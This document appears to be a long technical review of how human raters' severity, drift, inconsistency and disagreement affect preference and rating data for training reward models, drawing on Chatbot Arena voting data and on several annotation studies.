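If these totals are rewards in the Bradley-Terry model, raters who follow the guidelines choose A 60% of the time, while users choose it 31% of the time. Collecting more labels from the raters would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 31%. Guideline capture can therefore fully affect pairwise data even when rater severity has no effect.

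With enough pairs that differ in accuracy and warmth, an analyst could work out, for example, that raters weighted accuracy four times as heavily as warmth. That ratio would help the analyst check whether the raters followed the guidelines, but not how users would weight the two qualities.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models a rater's impression as the reward plus a bias that can depend on both the rater and the response. Severity is the special case in which the bias is the same for both responses, so it cancels when they are compared. A taste for warmth adds more to the warmer response, so it still affects the comparison. Andrich set such preferences aside because he thought them unlikely with test items. They are much more likely with chatbot responses, and when raters stand in for users, these preferences are what the company is trying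 to measure.

### Consistency, position and length

Raters also differ in how reliably they choose the response they think is better. A common model multiplies the difference in reward by a number for each rater, β (beta):

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ prefers } A) = \sigma\big(\beta_j (r_A - r_B)\big).$$

This multiplier is the same kind as φ in the generalized Rasch models, and pairing the responses doesn't remove it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the model gives each rater one value across all contexts. A rater who judges legal answers carefully but recipes carelessly therefore gets a value that is inaccurate for both.

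Some raters favor whichever response is on one side of the screen. In NVIDIA's data, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Their separate helpfulness scores also tended to be higher for the second response, so better models may have written more of the second responses. If a company places the responses at random, a position habit won't consistently favor one model, but the habit will still add noise.

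Randomizing which side each response appears on does not remove a rater's bias toward longer responses, because a response's length is the same on either side. In *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) estimate how strongly each rater reacts to features that should not matter, such as position or page design. Their model, factorBT, treats each choice as a mixture of a genuine comparison and a reaction to those features. The analyst has to declare in advance which features are irrelevant. This is easy for position but harder for length, because a user might want the longer answer.

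### What Crowd-BT can and cannot identify

The best-known extension of Bradley-Terry to unreliable raters is Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*. It gives each rater k a number, η (eta), for the probability that the rater agrees with the true order of a pair:

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ prefers } A) = \eta_k\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A).$$

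Suppose A leads by two logits. A rater with η = 1 follows the ordinary model and chooses A 88% of the time. This falls to 73% at η = 0.8 and to 50%, no better than chance, at η = 0.5. At η = 0 it is 12%, because the rater usually reverses the true order, perhaps after misreading the instructions.

If raters judge enough connected pairs, the model can estimate both the rewards (up to an added constant) and each rater's η. It then gives no weight to raters who guess and reverses the labels of raters who consistently choose the wrong response. A plain measure of agreement would class both groups as poor raters and lose the information in the second group's labels.

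The formula gives the same probabilities if every reward changes sign and every η becomes 1 − η, so the choices alone can't show whether most raters tend to pick the better answer or the worse one. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from the assumption that raters are good, or using gold pairs labelled by experts. If the guideline author labels those pairs, η measures agreement with that author.

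Crowd-BT also assumes that there is one true order. Suppose most raters in a pool use the guideline weights, but one rater, Lena, carefully applies the users' weights. If the two sets of weights favor different responses in half of the pairs, Lena will match the majority about half the time. Her η will be close to 0.5, and the model will discard her labels as guesses, even though she may be the only rater who represents users. Bugakova and colleagues similarly criticize Crowd-BT for treating biased raters as random and learning nothing from their answers.

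In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do not assume a true label. In their model, a rater either answers carefully, making a random draw from the population's preferences, or tosses a coin. They propose checking raters for self-consistency as an alternative to comparing them with an expert. Lena could pass such a test, but so could a rater who always picks the longer response.

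Pairwise choices are also poor evidence about hidden groups of raters. If raters choose A over B 60% of the time, most might firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B, or everyone might lean slightly towards A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying the mix of rater types requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise preferences.

### Ratings and preferences compared

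If severity were the main cause of disagreement, raters should agree much more when they compare responses than when they score them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 people in a graduate computer science course and 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. They scored the responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the pairs. Two people judged each pair.

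| Measure of agreement | Single ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, numerical scores | .48 | .43 |
| Weighted kappa, which response is better | .38 | .40 |
| Two raters made the same choice | 54% | 59% |

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that preferences were better data. The first row compares different quantities, a score for one response and a score for the difference between two. For the other two rows, they derived each rater's preference from that rater's own two scores, so severity had largely canceled in both formats. Most of the remaining disagreement must have had other causes.

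People matched their own answers (A, B or no preference) across formats only 60% of the time. The pairs that caused strong disagreement also changed, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes a case that may help explain this. Raters ranking two responses favored one for its density, while raters scoring them separately penalized the same response for it. The format may have changed how much weight raters gave density.

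In Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five raters per task scored both responses and then chose between them. Strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, compared with 0.55 between formats for Dsouza and Kovatchev. A higher correlation is unsurprising, because the raters chose just after scoring and the analysis averaged several people's answers. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed an overall preference 45.5% of the time, so preferences can capture differences that a five-point scale misses.

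Agreement on NVIDIA's raw preferences was moderate, with a kappa of 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept the three most similar raters' answers for each task, dropped tasks where even those were far apart, and dropped tasks where the average was near zero. These steps removed much of the disagreement, and would have removed the evidence of any split between raters who valued warmth and raters who valued accuracy.

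Reward models trained on the two formats performed almost equally well. On RewardBench, the best model trained only on helpfulness scores reached 93.0, and the best trained only on preferences reached 92.7. A model trained on scores first and preferences afterwards reached 93.7, or 94.1 with a further adjustment. In early experiments, preferences calculated from scores worked less well than preferences collected directly.

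*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest result in favor of comparison. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings by both pairwise comparison and rating, with five experts for each type of painting. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for preferences and 0.697 for ratings. Zhao and colleagues credit comparison with reducing differences in how experts use the scale. But constant severity can't explain the gap, because taking a point off every painting leaves an expert's ranking unchanged. A likelier reason is that rating 50 paintings with only five possible scores produces many ties.

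## Detecting and correcting drift

A severity estimate from January is a poor guide to a rater's June labels if the rater's standard has changed since. Companies can detect drift by having raters rescore the same responses later. To interpret the result, they need to know how much scores vary when raters' standards haven't changed.

### What can move an average score

Suppose a pool's average score falls from 5.0 to 4.6 over three months. The language model may have become worse, but the fall could also come from the raters or from the company's decisions. Having raters rescore unchanged responses helps separate these causes, because each cause produces a different pattern in the new scores.

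| Cause | Pattern in repeated scores of unchanged responses |
|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | Individual scores go up and down, but averages barely move |
| Drift in one rater | That rater's average moves and the others' stay where they were |
| Drift shared by the pool | Most raters' averages move in the same direction |
| New guidelines | Averages jump on the date of the change, mainly on the criteria it affected |
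| New raters | The pool's average moves, but no individual rater's does |

An analyst can see these patterns only if the company stores a rater identifier, a date and a guideline version with every label. A ruling from a calibration session or chat room counts as a new guideline version.

### How often raters repeat themselves

The simplest baseline is test-retest agreement, the rate at which people give the same answer when they see the same item twice. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%.

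Ordinary inconsistency, without any drift, can explain why a third of the choices changed. A rater whose chance of picking response A stays at 80% will make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The measured rate of repeated choices, 68.0%, has a margin of error of about 11 points, so a company that measured 60% among its own raters would have little evidence that they were less stable. Participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a change, so a forced choice might have produced a higher rate.

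When raters label the same items twice, the direction of their changes is more informative about drift than the number. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled examples of antithesis in research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each. One kept 61 labels and the other 67. The first person changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like random inconsistency. The second changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. Their rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers also rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another labelled on a different day, but stayed flat within each batch. Two changed labels are too few to confirm drift, so the hidden repeats alone would have missed it. But the items came in random order, so a stricter standard would have affected every group of papers about equally and done little harm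 to comparisons between groups.

Raters often change their scores slightly when they judge the same item again. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then did so again after a long delay with the order reversed. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point.

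An analyst can learn almost nothing about one rater's drift from a single repeated item. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University score the same research idea twice on a scale from 0 to 10, typically about three weeks apart. The intraclass correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.59. At that level of consistency, an individual's score has to move by about 4.4 points before an analyst can be confident that their view has changed. Averaging over 25 repeated items would lower this threshold to about 0.9 points, if the errors were independent.

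### Letting severity change over time

The Rasch model can accommodate drift if each rater has a separate severity for each period. The single severity ρ_j becomes ρ_jt, where t is the week or month:

$$\log\frac{P_{nijkt}}{P_{nij(k-1)t}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_{jt} - \tau_k .$$

Suppose Ines has a severity of 0 in week 1 and 0.8 in week 12. On a pass-or-fail question where the other terms are zero, her probability of passing a response of quality 1.0 falls from 73% to 55%.

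This model needs much more data. A rater with 600 labels over twelve weeks has only 50 for each weekly estimate, and estimates based on 50 labels will jump about even if the rater is steady. Analysts can reduce the noise by assuming that each week's severity is probably close to the previous week's:

$$\rho_{jt} \sim \text{Normal}(\rho_{j,t-1},\ \sigma_j^2).$$

σ_j describes how much rater j tends to drift from week to week, so it is near zero for a steady rater. The assumption suits gradual drift but smooths over sudden changes, so the analyst should allow a break on any date when the guidelines changed.

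Besides changes in severity, Mignemi and colleagues model carry-over, where the score of one response can depend on the quality of the response the rater saw just before. They also allow each rater's ability to distinguish good work from bad to change gradually over the sequence, as it might with practice or fatigue. Estimating either effect requires a record of the order in which each rater scored the responses.

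Some of these changes happen within a single sitting. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 images in sequence. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably during the session. One improved over the first images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers chose three workers as examples because they drifted, so the examples do not show how common drift is. A weekly severity estimate would average over a dip within a session, which is a good reason to spread repeated items through the session rather than put them all at the start.

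### Why shared drift looks like a change in quality

If every rater in the pool becomes half a logit stricter between week 1 and week 12 while the language model improves by half a logit, scores will stay the same, just as they would if neither had changed.

If severity can change from week to week, the two weeks are like two groups of raters with no responses in common. The model cannot separate a difference in severity from a difference in quality, however many labels the company collects. The analyst has to hold something constant across the two weeks, either a set of responses or a rater's severity.

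Zhang and Esposito relied on constant raters in their study of the AI job interviewer. In their model, the change in a batch's average score has two systematic parts:

$$\bar{y}_{t'} - \bar{y}_{t} = (\theta_{t'} - \theta_{t}) - \sum_j (s_{jt'} - s_{jt})\,\rho_j + \text{noise}.$$

Here θ_t is the agent's quality in batch t, and s_jt is the share of the batch that reviewer j scored. The sum is the change in the average severity of the reviewers who scored each batch. Between May 9 and August 10, the agent's adjusted quality rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the arrival of the stricter reviewer lowered the average score by 0.34. The raw average therefore rose by only 0.13 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

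Separating differences in reviewer severity from changes in the agent requires overlap. Comparing two reviewers' scores on the same batch shows how their severity differs, and comparing one reviewer's scores on two batches shows how the agent changed between them. These comparisons are valid if the company assigns interviews within a batch without regard to difficulty and each reviewer's severity stays constant.

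Zhang and Esposito could partly check whether severity was constant. The second reviewer was stricter than the first in all nine batches they shared, by between 0.53 and 0.90 standard deviations. The gap varied more than chance would predict but showed no trend, so neither reviewer seems to have moved steadily away from the other. If both had become more lenient together, the gap would have looked the same. They acknowledge that such a drift would be "indistinguishable from movement in the agent". Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which is some outside evidence that the agent improved. Having both reviewers rescore some of the March recordings in August would have been a more direct test of constant severity.

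### Using anchor items

Anchor items allow that kind of test. In this invented example, a pool of raters scores the same anchor items in weeks 1 and 12, along with a random sample of new responses each time.

| | Week 1 | Week 12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor items (the same responses) | 5.2 | 4.7 | −0.5 |
| New responses | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| New responses minus anchor items | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

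The anchor items did not change, so the half-point drop in their scores means the raters became stricter. By the week 1 standard, the new responses in week 12 would have scored 5.5 instead of 5.0. Response quality therefore rose by 0.5, even though the average score for new responses stayed flat.

Subtracting points works well enough in the middle of the scale. Near the ends, the company should instead fit one Rasch model to both weeks, keeping each anchor item's quality the same in both so that the other estimates adjust to fit.

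The correction can only be as precise as the drift estimate from the anchor items. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 1.2 points across anchor items, the company can estimate drift to within about 0.5 points with 20 items and about 0.3 with 50. With 20, it could barely distinguish a half-point drift from none.

The Duke study shows how much drift can matter. Between two rounds of scoring, Zhang and colleagues tuned a system for generating research ideas to match the first round of ratings, then used it to select ideas for the second. Each person also scored one unchanged human-written idea in both rounds as an anchor. Its average score rose by 0.44 points (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01), and after the researchers adjusted for this rise, the apparent improvement in the AI ideas disappeared. But with only one anchor per person, the estimate of drift is imprecise. The tuned system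 also had little room to show an improvement because, on average, nearly three of the six AI ideas each person scored were the same in both rounds. The study is therefore stronger evidence that drift could explain the gain than that tuning had no effect.

Anchor items also have to resemble the new responses. If raters have become stricter only about legal advice, a set of anchors containing only recipes won't show the drift. Anchors can go out of date, too. If a state changes its deadline for returning deposits, a letter that cites the old deadline deserves a lower score, and the company should drop that letter from the anchor set.

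A rater who remembers giving an anchor item a 5 may give it a 5 again to seem consistent, and the company will then underestimate the drift. Zhang and colleagues did not tell participants that an idea would return, and they shuffled the order each time. A company can do the same and leave long gaps between repeats. It should also avoid giving feedback on anchor items, because raters would learn the expected scores for those items and continue to drift on everything else.

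Another solution is to show each rater every anchor item only once, so that no rater can remember an earlier score for it. The company splits its anchors at random into sets X and Y. Ines scores X in week 1 and Y in week 12, while Omar scores Y in week 1 and X in week 12. Both weeks contain the same responses and the same raters, so the difference between the two weekly averages estimates the pool's average drift. This design can't measure Ines's drift separately from Omar's unless the company already knows how the two sets compare in quality.

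### How rescoring can produce false drift

School testing organizations have long checked for drift by having raters rescore answers from the year before. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), a report from the testing organization ETS, shows that the way organizations select these answers can make the usual analysis indicate drift where there is none.

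Suppose raters pass 90% of responses and fail 10%. They make some random errors, so if other raters immediately rescored the same responses by the same standard, 40% of the failed ones would pass and about 4.4% of the passed ones would fail. Among 1,000 responses, 40 would move in each direction, so the overall pass rate would stay at 90%.

The company now wants to check for drift. Few responses failed, so to get enough of them it picks 100 that failed and 100 that passed. When raters score them again by the same standard, 40 of the failed responses pass and about four of the passed responses fail. The pass rate rises from 50% to about 68%. A paired test, which compares each response's old and new scores, will falsely indicate that the raters have become much more lenient.

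If the company had instead picked 20 failed and 180 passed responses, matching their shares in the full set, eight would have moved in each direction and the pass rate would not have changed. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, the paired test kept false alarms under control with this proportional selection, but gave far too many with equal numbers from each score. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) had already examined how the selection of responses affects rescoring statistics. Kappa, a measure of agreement, can be misleading in the same way as an average.

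Donoghue and Sgammato recommend comparing responses that received the same original score. In the example, the analyst would take only the responses that failed the first time and count how many pass when rescored. If 40% passed on a second scoring in the original period, the standard has not changed if 40% still pass now, but raters have become stricter if only 25% do. The analyst repeats this for each original score and combines the results. In the simulated cases without drift, the combined tests falsely detected drift about 1 to 2% of the time, however the responses were selected. The version that weighted each original score by its frequency detected real drift slightly more often than the others.

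This method requires a second score from the original period. A company with only one label per response will have nothing to compare with later, so it should have a sample of responses scored twice at the start of a project.

The same error can affect anchor items. If a company picks anchors because they scored well, some of those scores will have been high by chance, and the anchors' average will fall the next time even if no rater drifts. With a pool average of 5.0 and a reliability of 0.6, anchors that first averaged 6.0 should average about 5.6 on a second scoring. The company can avoid this by choosing anchors at random, or by rescoring the chosen anchors and using only the new scores as the baseline.

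### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI reported shared drift among raters in 2019. In an early version of their project, raters scored texts from 1 to 10, and the scores tended to drift as the language model changed because raters adjusted to the kind of text they were now seeing. The researchers listed this among several problems with absolute scores but gave no figures.

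Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured a similar effect on a much larger scale in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions, meaning dated releases or models with published weights. They excluded names such as "gemini-pro" because a company could have changed the model behind the name.

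The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and when the same two unchanged models were compared, it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 alone, which supplied 92% of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both years, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

The share can rise because voters raise their standards, because they notice more flaws, or because the answers are worse, for instance if people ask harder questions. Chen and colleagues tested the last explanation. When they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, the rise barely changed, at 1.63 points a month. It was still 1.30 points on easy, single-turn English prompts. It also appeared among dated models from OpenAI and Anthropic (1.41 points) and between changes to the site's interface (1.03 to 2.61 points, depending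 on how finely the researchers divided the periods).

A changing mix of voters does not explain the rise either. Among 24,508 voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month when they compared each voter with their own earlier votes. Comparing the same voter on the same pair of models gave a rise of 2.30 points a month, though this estimate is less precise.

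Voters who joined later were also stricter from the start. On the same pair, a voter's first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they joined. If paid raters behave similarly, a company cannot restore an old standard by hiring new people, because recruits will bring current expectations.

These expectations seem to build up slowly, since voters were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. The pattern is consistent with voters raising their standards as AI improves in general, but models improved at an almost steady rate over time, so the data cannot separate this explanation from anything else that grew over the same months.

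Voters' preferences between the two answers were much steadier. Over the seven and a half months of 2024 data, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had a trend of 0.00 points a month. The data are consistent with a total change of up to about two points in either direction, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of models, before partly recovering and leveling off.

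Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from the end of the period would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from the start. Voters had become stricter, which roughly offset the improvement in the models, as in the example where new responses scored 5.0 in both weeks.

Chen and colleagues also used the unchanged models to correct for the drift. For each of 18 models with enough votes, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The number of models that appeared to be getting significantly worse fell from 17 to three, and one appeared to be getting better. A company could make the same correction by keeping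 a few old models in its rating queue.

An old model is a less exact anchor than an old response, because the model's answers change with new prompts. The public data contain no prompts or answers, so Chen and colleagues could not compare verdicts on identical text. They identified voters by network address, which can cover several people or only some of one person's votes. The voters were members of the public who chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, and paid raters with written guidelines might drift less. The data end in August 2024, so they do not show whether standards kept rising as quickly after that.

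The steady ranking is only partly reassuring for a company that trains on pairwise choices. Chen and colleagues point out that a pooled share can hide opposite changes in different pairs. Pairwise labels can also drift if raters change how much they value each quality. In the earlier example of accuracy and warmth, raters whose weight on accuracy fell from 0.8 to 0.6 would switch from response A to response B, even if they became no stricter. The Duke researchers found no such shift in how much their participants valued originality, clarity and other criteria. A company can check its own raters by showing them the same pairs again, as well as the same individual responses.

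### When raters learn or tire

Anchor items show that a standard has changed but not whether the new one is worse. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people label techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. The annotators included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 174 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again from scratch.

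The total number of technique labels hardly changed between rounds, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average people kept only 65% of their original labels for each technique. Monitoring the totals alone would have missed this change. People kept just 41% of their "liking" labels and often replaced the rest with a more specific technique. This looks more like learning to make finer distinctions than random inconsistency. Experts agreed with each other slightly more in the second round, while agreement among the others did not improve.

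Markiewicz and colleagues also found that language models labelled the other texts slightly better when they learned from the second set of labels. With 30 examples, one model's score rose from 0.521 to 0.536 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same 25 people labelled the test texts between the two rounds, so the improvement shows that the later labels were closer to the standard the group had settled into, which may or may not be a better one. The organizers also held a calibration session after the first round, so practice may not explain all of the change.

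If raters have learned to spot wrong legal deadlines, adjusting their labels to the week 1 standard would bring back the old mistakes. To tell whether a change is an improvement, the company needs evidence beyond the repeated scores, such as an expert's check of the deadlines or tenants' own choices.

Working conditions might also cause drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or distressing material could change which responses raters reward. They include a plan for testing this hypothesis but present no evidence of how common the effect is or whether it has influenced any deployed model. Most public evidence of strain among annotation workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from comparing ordinary responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain could carry over if the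 same people do both kinds of work.

Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that raters share, whatever its cause. Suppose rested raters choose a warmly reassuring response 50% of the time and strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If each group supplies half of the labels, the reward model learns from a 60% preference, however many labels the company collects. Averaging would help if strain pushed raters in different directions, but raters on one project often share deadlines and material.

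Preference datasets rarely record what a rater had been reading, how long they had been working or when they last took a break. A company could log this with little effort. For raters who already do both safety labelling and comparisons, it could also randomize which task comes first each day, then check whether their choices on the same anchor pairs depend on the order.

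## Choosing whether to correct, remove or replace raters

Once a company knows that Omar scores two points low or that Ines has drifted, it can adjust the scores, give some raters less weight, retrain them, remove them, take a majority vote or have a language model apply the guidelines instead. Each remedy suits a particular cause of disagreement and can damage the labels if the cause is something else.

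### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | What it assumes about disagreement | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust scores | Raters share an idea of quality but score at different levels | A rater's strictness is part of what users think |
| Weight raters | Some raters are more careless than others | A careful rater has an unusual view |
| Retrain | Raters have misunderstood the guidelines | Raters understand the guidelines but disagree with them |
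| Remove | A rater's labels contain nothing useful | The rater belongs to a group the labels should represent |
| Take a majority | There is one right answer, and raters make independent mistakes | Users themselves are split |
| Use a language model | The written guidelines contain the whole standard | The guidelines have gaps, or users would judge differently |

Suppose Lena, the rater from the earlier example who judges by the users' weights, chooses the tenant's letter while three colleagues choose the page that recommends a lawyer. If she misread the guidelines, retraining will help. If she clicked carelessly, the company loses little by counting her labels less. But if she is judging as a tenant would, retraining her, counting her labels less or taking a majority vote would hide the only label that reflects what a tenant would prefer.

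Before choosing, the company can show Lena the same pair again a few weeks later to help rule out carelessness, and ask for her reason to help separate a misreading from a different view. It should also keep the original labels so that an analyst can undo an adjustment, a weight or a majority vote. Retraining can't be undone this way, because nobody can recover the opinion Lena would have given without it.

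### Majority votes and filtering at OpenAI

OpenAI tried two of these remedies on its Reddit summaries in 2020. Taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each rater had an independent 72% chance of matching the researchers on every comparison, the majority would have agreed with them 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that raters shared some mistakes, or that every rater was close to guessing on some comparisons.

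Stiennon and colleagues report that filtering their data generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping workers with poorer agreement rates did not help either.

Weak labels can be useful because a reward model learns from many comparisons at once. A rater who picks the better summary 60% of the time is less informative than one who picks it 80%, but still moves the scores in the right direction on average. OpenAI had also fired its weakest raters by then, so the workers it tried leaving out were not the worst it had hired. A pool with many people answering at random might benefit more from filtering. The paper gives no figures for these attempts, so they are mainly a reason for a company to test a filter before relying on it.

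### Raters who contradict themselves

Filtering by agreement penalizes anyone who differs from the group. A company can instead check whether each rater's answers are consistent with one another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this check should come before combining labels, because some recorded preferences may not be preferences at all. They cite survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion.

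They looked for contradictions in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri's team used an embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings, to find similar items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 35.7% of 673 pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM, the main text gives 19.9% of 683 pairs, but an appendix gives about 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The higher figure fits the other results better. The two scores in a PRISM pair differed by 23.7 points on average, and if only 19.9% of pairs were inconsistent, the scores in those inconsistent pairs would have to differ by at least 58 points on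 average.

Ghafouri and colleagues then studied 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. They sorted these cases into four types, each with its own remedy.

| Type | Example | Share of cases | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
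| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 32% | Improve the question and interpret the label cautiously |
| Measurement artifact: the rater is confused or not reading carefully | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen raters |
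| Genuine but unsettled preference | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 2% | Use the label for training |

The types are useful, but the percentages depend heavily on the researchers' interpretation. They classed a case as a non-attitude largely because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks ended up in that category, partly because of this method. The researchers also do not report matching the conversation that came before each exchange, and someone might reasonably score "You're welcome" higher after good advice than after bad advice.

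PluriHarms contained no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri's team compared seven pairs of similar ones. The team judged that three pairs made the same request in different words. In these pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. In the other four pairs, the team thought one prompt was clearly more harmful, but in 7.9% of comparisons the rater scored the other prompt as more harmful by over 15 points.

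### What happened when the researchers filtered raters

The paper's most striking results come from a different measure of inconsistency, which does not use repeated or matched items. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance they would expect in a random set of the same rater's scores:

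$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of the same size}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all themes, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than those with above-median ratios. They conclude that inconsistency is not random noise, because the less consistent raters were also more permissive.

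They then simulated a small labeling project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the harm score was above 50. The detailed results suggest that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), compared with drawing from everyone. The paper reports 18.6%, but that figure seems to add the 11 labels that changed when only the less consistent raters voted, and those are the raters a company would be trying to remove.

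A more basic problem is that the inconsistency ratio can penalize raters for distinguishing between more and less harmful prompts. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts with different levels of harm, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a question about warning signs to a request for methods. One rater scores them 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If random sets of each rater's scores have a variance of 800, the first rater's ratio is about 0.01 and the second's is 1.0.

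The first rater treats the whole topic as harmful, while the second distinguishes between requests. Both might give the same scores if asked again, but only the second counts as inconsistent on this measure. The first rater's average is also higher, 90 compared with 50. The 13-point gap could therefore partly reflect a difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge each request, and a filter would remove the people who make finer distinctions.

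### Objections and replies

An embedding model can treat two texts as similar when people see an important difference. Ghafouri and colleagues address this for PRISM by limiting their 44 cases to identical exchanges. For PluriHarms, they read each pair and decided whether the prompts were equivalent. Changing the similarity threshold also made little difference to the share of inconsistent pairs. But the average scores for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points across the whole group. One prompt mentioned ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown, so raters may have noticed a difference that the researchers dismissed.

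The evidence from repeated items is also thin. It consists of 44 selected cases in PRISM and seven pairs in PluriHarms, and one researcher decided how people should have rated the pairs. The paper acknowledges these limits and leaves open how common the problem is. In a follow-up survey of only 15 people, two (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart to prompts with the same meaning.

Inattention is a simpler possible explanation for some of the contradictions. The researchers reply that contradictions remained among people who passed attention checks, and that they depended on wording and subject. But someone can concentrate on an attention check and then skim a greeting, and people probably skim greetings more than political questions, so inattention could still produce some of the same pattern.

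Critics could also say that statistical models with a term for each rater can already handle noisy labels. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that one noise term cannot distinguish a person with no preference from one whose preference depends on the wording. The company needs to drop the label in the first case and rewrite the question in the second. This is their strongest reply, and it holds even if their estimates are too high.

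One recommendation is to repeat 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In the example given, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points for a rater who gives the same answer 70% of the time, so a test that short can identify only very erratic raters. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would also pass, because repeats test only consistency.

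None of these results shows that the filtered labels are better. Filtering changed some majority labels, but the study had no independent reference for judging which labels were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains unknown whether filtering improves reward models. A company could check the changed labels by collecting fresh judgments from users on the same prompts. It could also train one reward model on all the labels and another on the filtered labels, then compare how well each predicts users' choices.

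### When severity is a considered threshold

Some differences between raters reflect who they are. Li and colleagues found that frequent social media users and people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings. Men, more educated people and political liberals gave lower ratings. These and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. The prompts varied so much in harm that traits could never have explained most of the variation. This is good evidence that severity is not always a mistake, but a company could not use the results to predict one person's threshold.

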